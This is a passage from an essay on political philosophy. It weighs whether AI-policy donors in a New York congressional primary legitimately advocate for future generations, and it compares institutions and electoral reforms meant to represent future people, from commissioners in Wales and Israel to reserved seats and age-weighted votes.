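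Lechterman's main example is American education. From the late 1990s, the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations promoted competition between schools and performance-based evaluation. In surveys, ordinary people were much less keen on market-based reforms than the wealthy were. But opponents had far less money and organization, and Lechterman thinks this muted their voices in the debate.

Lechterman's critique applies only partly to New York. The donors who supported Bores were up against some of the richest investors in the country, so they did not drown out a poor opponent. The people most likely to go unheard were residents who wanted to talk about rent. He also especially criticizes rich outsiders who push policies that mostly affect others. A donor in Berkeley has to obey federal AI laws too, so she is less of an outsider than an American philanthropist who lobbies for a new policy in Ghana.

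Lechterman also expected effective altruists to do politics badly, because their love of measurement would attract them to small campaigns with calculable results. He cites an Oxfam campaign in Ghana that, by the philosopher Peter Singer's estimate, returned 580% in one year. Neyman's figure of $700 a vote seems to reflect the same love of measurement, but Neyman recommended a long shot, whereas Lechterman predicted a preference for statistical certainty.

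Defenders of Brennan's kind of giving can answer the complaint about wealth by pointing to the legal limits. Because of the $7,000 cap, the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz could give Bores no more directly than an engineer with some savings could. But Brennan also repeats a friend's remark that the law gives the richest 10% more influence at the expense of the richest 1%. Giving the maximum to every candidate on Brennan's main list would have cost $64,000, which Brennan calls roughly the donation budget of someone at the 99th percentile of income who has pledged to give away a fixed share of that income. The limits also do not apply to super PACs, which paid for most of the advertising about Bores.

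Lechterman allows some exceptions, including for donors who use wealth to counteract other powerful forces, such as tobacco companies marketing in developing countries. He borrows the idea from Michael Walzer, who thought that a foreign state should normally stay out of a civil war but could intervene to offset another foreign state's intervention. Public First's early spending against Leading the Future fits this exception well. Its later spending fits less well, because Bores's supporters ended up spending about twice as much as his opponents, and an exception for offsetting the other side's spending doesn't obviously cover exceeding it.

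Donors may also pay to help those with the most at stake advocate for themselves, but nobody can do this for people who don't exist yet. Lechterman also accepts that in a dire emergency, people may trade some respect for a better chance of survival. Donors who expect an AI takeover soon would probably say they are in such an emergency. But the two sides disagree about whether there is one, and if any rich person could invoke this exception by sincerely predicting disaster, the limits on donors would not restrain anyone.

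Taken strictly, Lechterman's principle rules out much of ordinary politics. Campaigns benefit from fame, good looks and free time as well as money, and Jack Schlossberg's family name is no better evidence of good judgement than Andreessen's wealth. The principle is more plausible as a reason to limit very large differences in spending than as a reason for someone like Kaufman not to donate his $3,500.

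### Whether the district's voters still decide

Manhattan voters, rather than donors from Berkeley, decided the NY-12 primary. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported a result that AI groups had spent heavily to prevent. Voters in Oregon had already rejected Flynn. A commenter on Kaufman's essay calculated that the AI groups had spent about $270 for each of the roughly 100,000 votes in the New York primary, which ought to have been enough if money alone could win a seat.

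Another comment describes outside influence that few people would object to. Manuel Allgaier told a friend who lived in the district, a registered Democrat, about Bores. She did her own research, decided to vote for him and recommended him to friends and colleagues. Allgaier gave her a reason to look into a candidate and left the judgement to her, which is what Lechterman asks for. It would be harder to say the same of showing someone twenty advertisements in an evening.

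But voters choose only among the candidates who reach the ballot with enough money to be noticed, and early donations help decide who those candidates are. Donors on both sides also cared about the example the race would set for politicians elsewhere. If a state senator in Ohio drops an AI bill because of what happened in Manhattan, neither Manhattan's voters nor Ohio's chose that result.

After Flynn lost, some people in effective altruism questioned whether the movement should seek office. They argued that a single new member of Congress can do little, and that a movement with its own candidates would become a faction of the Democratic Party and give its opponents a reason to attack it. They preferred to persuade officials already in office. Most of these doubts are about tactics, but Turner avoids political giving because he doesn't feel he understands it well enough. He says it is often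 hard to tell, even in retrospect, whether a gift made any difference. A donor who can't tell whether her gifts help future people should be modest about claiming to serve them faithfully.

### If catastrophe could come within years

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months", according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He meant that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die.

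Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. In an interview published by Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The second number is higher because it includes cases where AI could take over but doesn't.

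If he is even roughly right, a donor does not need to speak for people in 2090, because the danger threatens today's voters, who can decide for themselves how much to do about it.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case with much lower estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) to get a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Since the world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, an average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 5/9 × 1.85%, or roughly 1%, which they say is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The same calculation for AI alone gives about 0.6%. Christiano's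 estimate is far higher. Even if a takeover killed only half of humanity, a 10% chance of one would give each person a 5% chance of dying within a single year.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think governments should not base policy on the enormous number of future lives at stake, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk, a policy they call "democratically unacceptable". In politics, they say, people who care about the distant future should commit to the cost-benefit approach, which would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on future lives. Those people can still try to persuade the living to pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which civilization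 could recover.

This argument is better for most AI-risk donors than the one about representation because it addresses living people, who can reply. Neyman had already used a version of it. It is equally available to donors who want faster AI, who can appeal to living patients.

Future people still matter where their interests differ from ours. Bostrom's comparison with surgery shows how taking a large risk could be in the interest of people alive today, and lock-in might happen too gradually to frighten any one group of voters into acting. Short timelines also make congressional races less useful. Bores would have taken office in January 2027 as one new member out of 435, so a donor who expected a takeover by the end of that year might have done more good by trying to influence people already in power.

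### What the public wants

Living voters can judge for themselves only if somebody listens to them, and most say they want more regulation. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026).

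People are also uneasy about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In another September poll, covered in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

On the general direction of policy, donors who want stricter rules are amplifying a view that most Americans hold. Donors who want lighter rules have much less public support, although Leading the Future says it also favours regulation and wants Congress to write it. Asking people whether the government does "too little" doesn't show which level of government they think should do more. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans also gave similar importance to promoting innovation, so neither group of donors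 represents everything the public wants.

Donors who fear AI catastrophe give AI a much higher priority than voters do. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want politicians to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A group that spends $15 million to make AI the main subject of a primary is changing the agenda, even if most voters agree with it about AI. The polls also don't show that people want the particular rules donors want. Someone who tells a pollster that the government does too little about AI may be thinking about a data centre next door or her daughter's job rather than an AI takeover.

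Whether the money overrides the public also depends on who would have won without it. In New York, Lasher and Bores both supported the RAISE Act, so voters who wanted regulation could have chosen either of them. The AI groups spent about $27 million on a race whose outcome made little difference to the policy most people say they want. The money might matter more in a race between a supporter and an opponent of regulation, where industry spending could defeat a candidate who shared the voters' views on AI.

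The public doesn't seem to want either group of donors in charge. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A poll of people alive in 2026 can support a donor's claim to speak for those people, but it is very weak evidence about people in 2100.

### Representatives, advocates or neither

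Donors would represent future generations in the usual democratic sense only if someone entitled to do so had authorized them and someone had the power to remove them for doing the job badly. No donor on either side in New York met either condition. Nor do they qualify on the looser view that a representative is anyone an audience accepts as one, because none of them claimed to represent future generations and no audience accepted them as doing so. A defender could argue that whoever serves future people represents them. On that view, Kaufman or Andreessen might turn out to have represented people in 2100, but neither could know that now, and a legislator today would have no reason to give either of them special weight.

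Legitimate advocacy requires much less. An advocate has to obey the law, be open about who she is and what she wants, give honest reasons, and leave the decision to voters and officials who are free to refuse. Kaufman and Neyman easily meet this standard because they gave limited amounts and published their reasoning, including their doubts. An investor who gave $3,500 to one of Bores's rivals and explained that he wanted faster cures would meet it just as well.

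The large donors on both sides do less well. Leading the Future named its main funders, but voters who saw its advertisements about Palantir did not learn why the network wanted to defeat Bores. The Public First network said it wanted stronger AI safeguards, but the public cannot trace most of the money in its committee to named people. Both networks would have been better advocates if they had been as open as Neyman was.

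A critic who concludes that the donors were neither representatives nor legitimate advocates has to show that what they did was wrong even though it was legal. One way is to follow Lechterman and hold that nobody should turn superior wealth into political influence. By that standard, the largest donors on both sides of the AI dispute acted wrongly, as did Michael Bloomberg, who backed Lasher, and wealthy donors who fund campaigns about abortion. This position is consistent, and a critic can hold it without deciding who was right about AI. A critic who objects to only one side's donations has to prove some other fault, such as deception.

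## Offices that speak for future generations

Some parliaments and governments have given officials the job of speaking for future people, whereas nobody had authorized the donors in New York to act for people born in 2090. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, calls a body with this job an institutional proxy representative, or proxy for short. The officials present their own interpretation of what future people need.

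Rose's definition of a proxy has three conditions. The body must bring future generations' interests into political decisions, with regular access to parliament or government and a remit that covers more than one policy area. It must have officeholders who accept the task, which excludes offices that exist only on paper. And parliament or government must recognize it as standing for future generations. Rose takes the third condition from Rehfeld's audience theory, so a lazy or biased commissioner's office would still count as a proxy if parliament recognized it.

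Rose searched countries that Freedom House rates as free and found 25 proxies for future generations, 16 of which still existed. He sorted them by the kind of people who serve on them.

| Type | Members | Example | Found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts, usually barred from holding political office at the same time | Welsh Future Generations Commissioner | 9 | 4 |
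| Advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials with other duties | Finland's Committee for the Future | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Delegates from employers, unions, campaign groups and others | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development | 10 | 8 |

The stakeholder councils are the least conspicuous proxies and have the highest survival rate, possibly because employers and unions will defend a body they sit on. All the proxies with "future generations" in their names are independent guardians. As a group, independent guardians have the widest range of powers and the lowest survival rate.

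Rose's search left out Singapore, which Freedom House does not rate as free. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) include Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a research unit in the prime minister's office. They also describe Uruguay's parliamentary committee as technocratic, with little public involvement.

### Appointment, term, remit and powers

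The body that appoints a commissioner is often the one she is supposed to criticize. Welsh ministers choose the Welsh commissioner, who then reviews their decisions. Some experts interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues would have the Welsh parliament choose instead.

Israel had a more elaborate procedure for choosing the head of its Knesset Commission for Future Generations, which reprinted the law setting out the procedure in a paper about its work. Three academics and three members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, drew up a shortlist of at least two people, each of whom needed four of the six votes. The speaker of the Knesset then chose one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. Candidates had to have stayed out of party politics for the previous two years.

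The Israeli commissioner served for five years and could be reappointed, while the first Welsh commissioner had a single seven-year term. A single term is probably better for independence, because a commissioner who wants a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it. However, it also forces good commissioners to leave.

Israel's law listed twelve subjects, including health, education, the economy and technology, whereas Hungary's ombudsman dealt mainly with the environment. In *Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey favour a clearly limited remit. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of indicative representation, in which someone independent and impartial acts as the represented would in the same circumstances, much as a jury stands in for the public. They think such representation requires a clear brief, and doubt that it fits an office like Israel's, which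 could take up almost anything except defence and foreign affairs.

AI is hard for an office with a limited remit to cover because it affects schools, hospitals, courts and armies. An environmental ombudsman could object to the water a data centre uses but not to a model that might escape its developer's control.

Nearly all of Rose's 25 proxies can publish, advise and make recommendations, but very few can investigate complaints, demand undisclosed documents, delay a decision or go to court. Rose calls a power "hard" if it forces officials to deal visibly with the proxy's arguments. The mildest hard power is a right to a written reply that justifies any departure from the proxy's advice. Only four of the proxies had any hard power. Averchenkova and colleagues describe the Welsh commissioner as the only one still operating that has such a power, but Belgium's council seems to qualify too,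 since the government must give reasons when it rejects the council's advice.

When an office can intervene matters as much as its formal powers. All 25 proxies can try to put a subject on the political agenda, but fewer than half take part in drafting policy. Only the Israeli commissioner had a role when parliament adopted policy.

### Caney's criteria

Byskov and Hyams list four criteria that the political philosopher Simon Caney proposed for judging arrangements of this kind. Moral legitimacy includes whether the right people are serving as representatives. Effectiveness is how well an arrangement protects future people. Political sustainability is how likely it is to last, and political accessibility is how likely a country is to adopt it, given the country's current situation.

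The criteria can conflict. A parliament is more willing to create an office that can't interfere with it, so greater accessibility tends to mean less effectiveness.

In *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*, a later essay on international bodies, Caney (2022) gives a slightly different list that omits sustainability as a separate criterion and adds justice and liberty for people alive now. He also distinguishes three senses of effectiveness: solving a problem completely, doing better than the alternatives, and making a positive difference. No office has eliminated presentism in a democracy, so the fairest test of existing offices is whether they have made a positive difference.

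### Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman

The Knesset created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, about five months after the politician Yosef Lapid introduced the bill. Its only commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, received every bill and could demand information from ministries, local authorities and state companies. If he declared that a bill was particularly relevant to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The full Knesset then received a summary of that opinion along with the bill.

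FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) suggests that the right to preparation time was the commissioner's most significant power, because he could use it to delay legislation. Commissioner Shoham seldom did so. *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (Smith, 2019) reports that Shoham found delays risked antagonizing everyone, so he used the power quietly and avoided formal threats when he could.

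Shoham had some influence on pensions. He sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law, which followed a crisis in funds whose managers had misjudged future trends. This work was useful, but workers alive at the time also had an interest in it, so it is a weak test of whether he could win something for future generations against the wishes of living people.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him. Lapid had left parliament by then. Members complained about the commission's cost and its authority to interfere in their work. Some religious politicians also suspected Shoham of a secular bias. He recalled people asking him where he got the authority to decide what was good for those not yet born.

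Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, usually called an ombudsman, began work in 2008, after a non-governmental organization had campaigned for it since 2000. Sándor Fülöp, the first and only holder of the office, investigated citizens' complaints and could challenge laws in the Constitutional Court. He could also suspend official decisions that threatened irreversible damage to the environment. He never used this power, partly because he had few staff and partly because he thought it would involve an oversight office in governing.

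In 2011 the governing party, Fidesz, adopted a new constitution and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman. Fülöp opposed the change at the draft stage, warning that it would create "an absolutely insignificant deputy institution", but could not prevent it. His successors are deputies who need the general ombudsman's agreement to investigate or issue an opinion. The deputy's post still existed in June 2026.

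Hungary's ombudsman, Fülöp, lost his office under a new constitution that also removed many other checks on the government. He had come into conflict with wealthy supporters of the ruling party. A weaker office that annoyed the same people might also have been lost, so the office's power may not be why he lost it.

### Wales and Finland

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created the Welsh commissioner's office and requires the Welsh government and dozens of other public bodies to consider the long term. The commissioner can review how a body is doing this and make recommendations. The body must then publish a response and, if it has not followed a recommendation, explain why. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used the review power twice in seven years.

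Howe's best-known intervention was against a proposed £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. She argued that the road conflicted with the Act on environmental, financial and equity grounds, and that the money would be better spent on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. The government cancelled the road in 2019, and the first minister said the Act had been instrumental in the decision.

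Business groups had criticized Howe for opposing the road. Averchenkova and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate the Act's influence from other factors, and ministers might have cancelled a very expensive road through a sensitive landscape anyway. But Howe at least gave them a legal reason to cancel it and a public argument they had to answer.

Her successor, Derek Walker, holds an office with no right to sue or delay anything. Its budget peaked at £1.8 million under Howe. The office was still operating in June 2026, though two of the experts interviewed that spring had warned that the May election could change its political support. Many of the most important decisions affecting Wales, including most regulation of AI companies, are made in London.

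Finland's Committee for the Future, set up by parliament in 1993, consists of 17 ordinary members of parliament from all parties. They study technological change, advise other committees and consider possible futures 20 to 50 years ahead. Each government must produce a Report on the Future during its term, and the committee examines the report and holds ministers to its long-term goals.

The committee's influence is difficult to trace to particular decisions, because it mainly advises and other committees deal with most bills. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that it should count as a representative of future generations, since its remit is wider and it promotes their interests rather than acting for them. Its members also face the same voters as their colleagues. But it was still operating in 2026, 33 years after it began.

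Caney's criteria bring out how differently the four have fared.

| Office | Moral legitimacy | Effectiveness | Political sustainability | Political accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Careful selection, but critics disputed the commissioner's authority | Some influence on bills | One term | Quick to create, but dependent on one politician |
| Hungary | Grounded in a constitutional duty to protect the environment | Strong powers over a limited subject | About three years in its original form | Took seven years of campaigning |
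| Wales | Preceded by a national consultation, but ministers appoint | Helped to stop a motorway | Ten years so far | Built on an existing duty in Welsh law |
| Finland | Voters elect its members | Hard to measure | 33 years so far | Parliament could create it from its own members |

It is unclear how far other countries could copy these offices. Averchenkova and colleagues observe that places with dedicated institutions tend to be small or young democracies, which may be more willing to experiment. A US commissioner would face a much larger government and far more organized opposition than Howe did in Cardiff.

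### The United Nations and the European Union

Campaigners have wanted an international office of this kind since at least 1992, when Malta proposed a UN guardian who could argue for future generations before any institution whose decisions might affect them. A proposal for a UN high commissioner narrowly failed at the Rio+20 summit in 2012. Some governments feared that a single commissioner would not understand poorer countries' difficulties. The Mary Robinson Foundation suggested a commission instead, with members from rich and poor countries.

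In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist. Its commitments include managing the risks of new technologies and sharing their benefits. The Declaration is not legally binding and creates no guardian. It notes Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a special envoy and provides for a high-level review meeting during the Assembly session that begins in 2028.

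Caney thinks an envoy would be easier to get than a high commissioner but might have less influence. An envoy is easier to get largely because a secretary-general can appoint one once the UN has authorized the subject, while the General Assembly has to establish a high commissioner.

Glenn Micallef became the European Union's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport in December 2024. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, asked him to prepare a strategy on intergenerational fairness. As a member of the Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, he can argue for future people while colleagues are still drafting. He has no veto, and the commissioners decide collectively, so he can be outvoted. The president can also require him to resign.

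### What these offices have done about AI

None of these offices' best-known decisions was about AI. Israel's commissioner had authority over technology, and a Knesset document gave genetic engineering and technological change as examples of what he might examine. But his office closed long before today's AI systems existed. Hungary's ombudsman had no obvious authority over AI unless it damaged the environment. The Welsh duties cover public bodies that buy or use AI, but not the private companies that develop it.

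Finland's committee has the clearest connection to AI, because assessing technology is part of its regular work. In 2021, its members questioned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, at a hearing. The hearing was a useful demonstration, but it decided nothing about how Finland should regulate such models.

At the UN, governments dealt with AI mainly in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted alongside the Declaration. They promised to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither has the specific job of representing future people.

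The law that creates an office for future generations could make AI harder to overlook by requiring the office to consider existential risks from technology. In *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, Otten cites a recommendation by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan that any such institution have this explicit mandate. The mandate would be sensible, provided it also covered the benefits that future people might lose through delay.

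### The dilemma of power

Otten describes a problem that confronts anyone designing these offices:

1. The more political power an office has, the more effective it will be.
2. The more political power it has, the less democratically legitimate it will be.

So making an office more effective makes it less legitimate.

Rose's figures cast some doubt on the first premise. He scored each proxy out of 21 for its powers, its access to different stages of policymaking and branches of government, and its legal protection. The two highest scorers, in Hungary and Israel, no longer exist, and neither do the four lowest. Politicians may abolish a strong office because they see it as a rival, or a weak one because they think it wastes money. A less powerful office that lasts thirty years may do more for future people than one abolished after three because it had too much power.

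Six abolished offices are not much evidence, though, and their histories differed. One of the weak offices, an earlier Welsh commissioner, was temporary until the present office was ready. Members of another, France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, protested that they had little influence.

Smith challenges the second premise. He says these offices have what the historian Pierre Rosanvallon calls "derivative legitimacy", because an elected legislature creates them and can take away their powers. No such office has ever had the authority over a parliament that many constitutional courts have. On this view, a commissioner can be unelected without being undemocratic, just as an auditor can.

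But the power that makes the office legitimate also makes it easy to abolish. A government that creates a commissioner to restrain its short-sightedness can abolish the post if she does so. Few voters will object, because the people who lose most haven't been born. Putting the office into the constitution would make it safer, but Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that this weakens its derivative legitimacy and makes the office harder to create. In Hungary, constitutional protection didn't help once the government had enough votes to replace the constitution.

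A moderate solution is to require ministers to consider the office's advice at important stages and explain publicly when they reject it. Averchenkova and colleagues take this idea from bodies that advise governments on climate. The protection against abolition that their interviewees mentioned most often was support from several parties. Smith would involve ordinary citizens in the office's work, which might give it defenders outside parliament.

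Advice and explanation may achieve little if the law sets no clear standard. In the Oxford Martin School's *Governing for future generations*, Caney doubts that an ombudsman can be better than the laws an ombudsman has to uphold. This is a particular problem with AI, because an ombudsman in a country with no AI law has very little to enforce.

### A right to propose laws or a right to veto them

In *Four Branches Model of Government*, the political theorist Jörg Tremmel (2021) suggests adding a fourth branch for future generations alongside the legislature, executive and judiciary. It could introduce bills in parliament but not block parliament's own. Parliament would still make the final decision, but members who wanted to ignore a long-term problem would have to do so openly.

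A right of proposal directly addresses one form of the negligence that Setälä describes, in which legislators leave future interests off the agenda. It also fits Tremmel's concern that long-lasting constitutions limit the sovereignty of later generations, since later legislators can repeal the resulting laws through the ordinary process. Its weakness is that a majority can reject every proposal. Israel's commission also had authority to initiate bills, and legislators still thought it interfered too much.

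Otten instead wants to give a veto to an institution outside parliament, so that the people who hold it don't have to seek re-election. They could block only laws that would seriously harm future generations, under a precise mandate written by someone else. He argues that this wouldn't be undemocratic, because the all-affected principle gives the unborn a claim to a representative with enough power to protect them. He adds that even a theory that restricts votes to a state's citizens can allow outsiders some protection from decisions that would badly harm them.

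The argument supports a power to protect future people better than it supports giving one office that power permanently. Officials would still have to interpret "serious harm", and future people could not correct them. If parliament voted to close the office, the office could also call that a serious harm to future generations and veto the vote. Unless the founding law prevents this, the office loses the derivative legitimacy that Smith relies on.

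A more practical objection for AI is that a veto can stop a law but can't make parliament pass one. If companies are allowed to release powerful models unless a law forbids it, vetoing a safety bill leaves them free to do so. A right to propose laws would be more useful to someone who thinks parliament is doing too little, and a veto to someone who thinks it is about to do something harmful. Otten thinks the case for strong powers applies mainly to environmental damage, where he believes the harms are greatest.

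It seems a better compromise to let these offices temporarily delay decisions that later parliaments could not easily reverse. An elected majority could still pass its law after hearing the objection. The delay would need a short time limit, because holding up a safety law for six months may matter a great deal when models are improving quickly.

### An office reviews an AI bill

Suppose a country's technology ministry drafts a bill in early 2027 to license the most powerful AI models. Developers must pass safety tests before release. Each licence lasts 20 years, and a government that withdraws one early must compensate the developer. The ministry has estimated the bill's effects on jobs, growth and accidents up to 2037.

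The country has a future generations commissioner with powers like those of the Welsh commissioner. Ministers appointed her that January for a single seven-year term. She can review the ministry but not parliament. She finds that the ministry's estimates leave out everyone born after 2037, and that compensation could make it too expensive for a later government to adopt stricter rules or a different system altogether.

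Medical researchers tell her that slow testing will hold back new drugs, while AI-safety groups say the tests are too easy. She cannot ask people born in 2040 which they would prefer, so she leaves parliament to decide how strict the tests should be. Her report recommends five-year licences, no compensation for early withdrawal, and a longer assessment that counts both the risks of release and the harm from delay.

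The ministry has to publish a reply. It agrees to the longer assessment but keeps the 20-year licences and the compensation, arguing that companies won't otherwise pay for expensive testing. The law only requires it to give reasons, so it can overrule her this way. Members of parliament can use her report to amend the bill, or they can pass it unchanged by a simple majority. She can't delay the vote or take the ministry to court, and because the developers are private companies, she can't make them hand over their test results.

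With the powers Israel gave its commissioner for future generations, the commissioner could have asked the committee for time to prepare an opinion. Under Tremmel's system, a body like hers could propose its own bill for five-year licences. A veto might let her block the 20-year licences, but it would also let a different commissioner, more worried about lost cures, block the whole bill.

Her job security depends on the law that created her office. If that law copied Israel's rules on removal, the speaker of parliament could dismiss her with a committee's agreement, but only for conduct unfit for the post, permanent incapacity or a serious enough crime. Disagreeing with ministers about AI would not be enough. Ministers could still cut her budget if they controlled it, and a majority in parliament could abolish her office. If they do neither, they can choose a more agreeable successor when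 her term ends in January 2034, 13 years before the licences expire.

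## Votes, seats and citizens' assemblies for future people

A commissioner can advise a parliament, but only the elected members vote. More ambitious proposals change who sits in the legislature, how much each ballot counts, or how soon a majority may act. Future people cannot choose anyone under these proposals, so the choice is left to some group of living people or to chance.

| Proposal | Who chooses the representatives | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
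|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Environmentalists | Propose bills and vote | The other members, by outvoting them |
| Delay by a minority | All voters, at ordinary elections | Hold up a bill until after an election, or force a referendum | A court, then the next legislature or the voters |
| Votes weighted by age | All voters, with unequal votes | Use a legislator's ordinary powers | Voters, at the next election |
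| Votes for children | All voters, with extra votes for parents | Use a legislator's ordinary powers | Voters, at the next election |
| Advisory assembly | A lottery | Publish recommendations | The government, by ignoring them |
| Upper house chosen by lot | A lottery | Propose laws and block them | The lower house can reject its bills but cannot override its refusals |

### Seats for deputies of the future

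In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future generations. These deputies could introduce bills and vote like any other member. Dobson did not say how many there should be. In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016), the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli assumes they would hold 5% or 10% of the seats. In the US House, 5% would be about 22 of 435.

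Only what Dobson calls the environmental sustainability lobby, meaning environmentalists and their organizations, could stand or vote for these seats. Ekeli calls this a restricted franchise. It is supposed to solve the problem of accountability by making these voters proxies for future people. Environmentalists presumably care about later generations and know something about the dangers, so they would vote out a deputy who did the job badly.

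An obvious objection is that environmentalists would have two votes and everyone else one. Dobson replies that they could give up their ordinary vote, and might not mind much, because a vote for future generations is also largely a vote for the politics they want today. Ekeli thinks this might solve the problem. Everyone would then have one vote, but the votes would not carry equal weight. If 2% of voters elected 5% of the members, each of them would have about 2.6 times as much representation as any other voter.

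Ekeli's other main objection is that the law would settle in advance who speaks for the future, although reasonable people disagree about who should. Environmentalists are not the only people who care about later generations, and they have no special insight into pension plans or public debt. They have no special insight into AI either, but a legislature could create a separate electorate for it. The legislature would then have to decide whether AI-safety groups, patients' groups and AI companies belonged in that electorate, and its decision would largely determine which deputies won. Any company left out could found a non-profit and apply to join.

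A defender can answer that the electorate should be broad and its deputies free to disagree. Ekeli himself says the deputies' votes matter less than the arguments and information they would bring, and those could be just as useful if the deputies contradicted one another. But a right to speak in debates would achieve much the same thing without giving anyone an extra share of the votes.

Ekeli also doubts that so few deputies could restrain a short-sighted majority, though he notes that they could trade votes on minor issues for support on important ones. But they might be very powerful in a closely divided legislature. If the other 413 members of the House split 207 to 206, the 22 deputies would decide every vote, and both parties would have good reason to try to capture the small electorate that chose them.

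### A minority's right to delay

Ekeli prefers to give new powers to ordinary legislators. Under his proposal, any third of the members could postpone a bill until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm later generations. They could instead demand a referendum, held one to two years later so that voters had time to learn about the issue.

The minority would first have to make a plausible case that the bill could cause such harm. The burden of proof would then shift to the minority's opponents. If enough members wanted to stop the delay (Ekeli suggests 10%), they could take the dispute to a constitutional court. The judges could reject the delay if they found the case unconvincing or thought the minority was abusing its right.

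This plan gives no group special standing to speak for future people. The legislators answer to the whole electorate, and a majority still makes the final decision, either in the next legislature or in a referendum. Ekeli expects the majority to take the minority's concerns more seriously under the threat of delay, because it wants to avoid waiting.

An opposition party could easily abuse the rule by claiming to be concerned about future people whenever it disliked a bill. Ekeli replies that the party would have to defend its case in public and perhaps in court, and that voters could punish it. He adds that even an abusive delay may produce a better debate about the future, but that would hardly make up for delaying an urgent bill. The court is also a doubtful safeguard, because judges would have to compare forecasts of what AI will do over several decades.

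The rule also lets a minority obstruct the majority, which may seem undemocratic. Ekeli answers that democratic legitimacy has never required majorities to get their way immediately, and that a majority's decision has more authority after careful discussion. This defends a delay well if the delay ends on a fixed date. He concedes that the rule would be useless if more than two-thirds of legislators permanently ignored the future. It also wouldn't address neglect, since a minority can't delay a bill that nobody has introduced.

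### Votes weighted by age and votes cast for children

A country could instead give younger voters more votes because they will live with the results for longer. If votes depended on remaining life expectancy, a 20-year-old with about 60 years left might have four votes and a 70-year-old with about 15 years left might have one.

Giving young people extra votes violates the rule of one person, one vote. The usual reply is that everybody is young once, so people would have equal power over a whole life, even if not on any given day. That is true for someone who lives her whole life under the system, but not for a woman who is 70 when it starts, because she loses influence now and never had the extra votes when she was 20.

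Weighting votes by age would also help the unborn only indirectly. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that young people may prefer adapting to climate change over cutting emissions, because adapting helps them fairly soon, while cutting emissions mostly helps people much later. Young voters might similarly choose AI rules that protect their jobs until 2070 but cause trouble afterwards.

Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, would let parents cast extra ballots for children too young to vote. Two parents with three children would have five votes between them. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill list the idea among several that seem promising but need more research.

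Campos objects that giving parents extra votes for their children favours parents of large families. A reasonable reply is that the extra votes belong to the children, who are citizens and will live under today's laws longer than anyone else. At present, a couple with three children has no more votes than a childless couple. But because the ballot is secret, nobody can check whether a father used his daughter's vote for her benefit or his own. The scheme also can't represent a child who will be born in 2090, because she has no parent who could vote for her now.

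A legislature could try to represent future generations by giving every adult a second ballot to cast on their behalf. This would keep votes equal, but it would change the result only if people voted differently on the two ballots. Someone who thinks her party has the best AI policy will probably think it is best for people in 2090 too.

### Chambers chosen by lot

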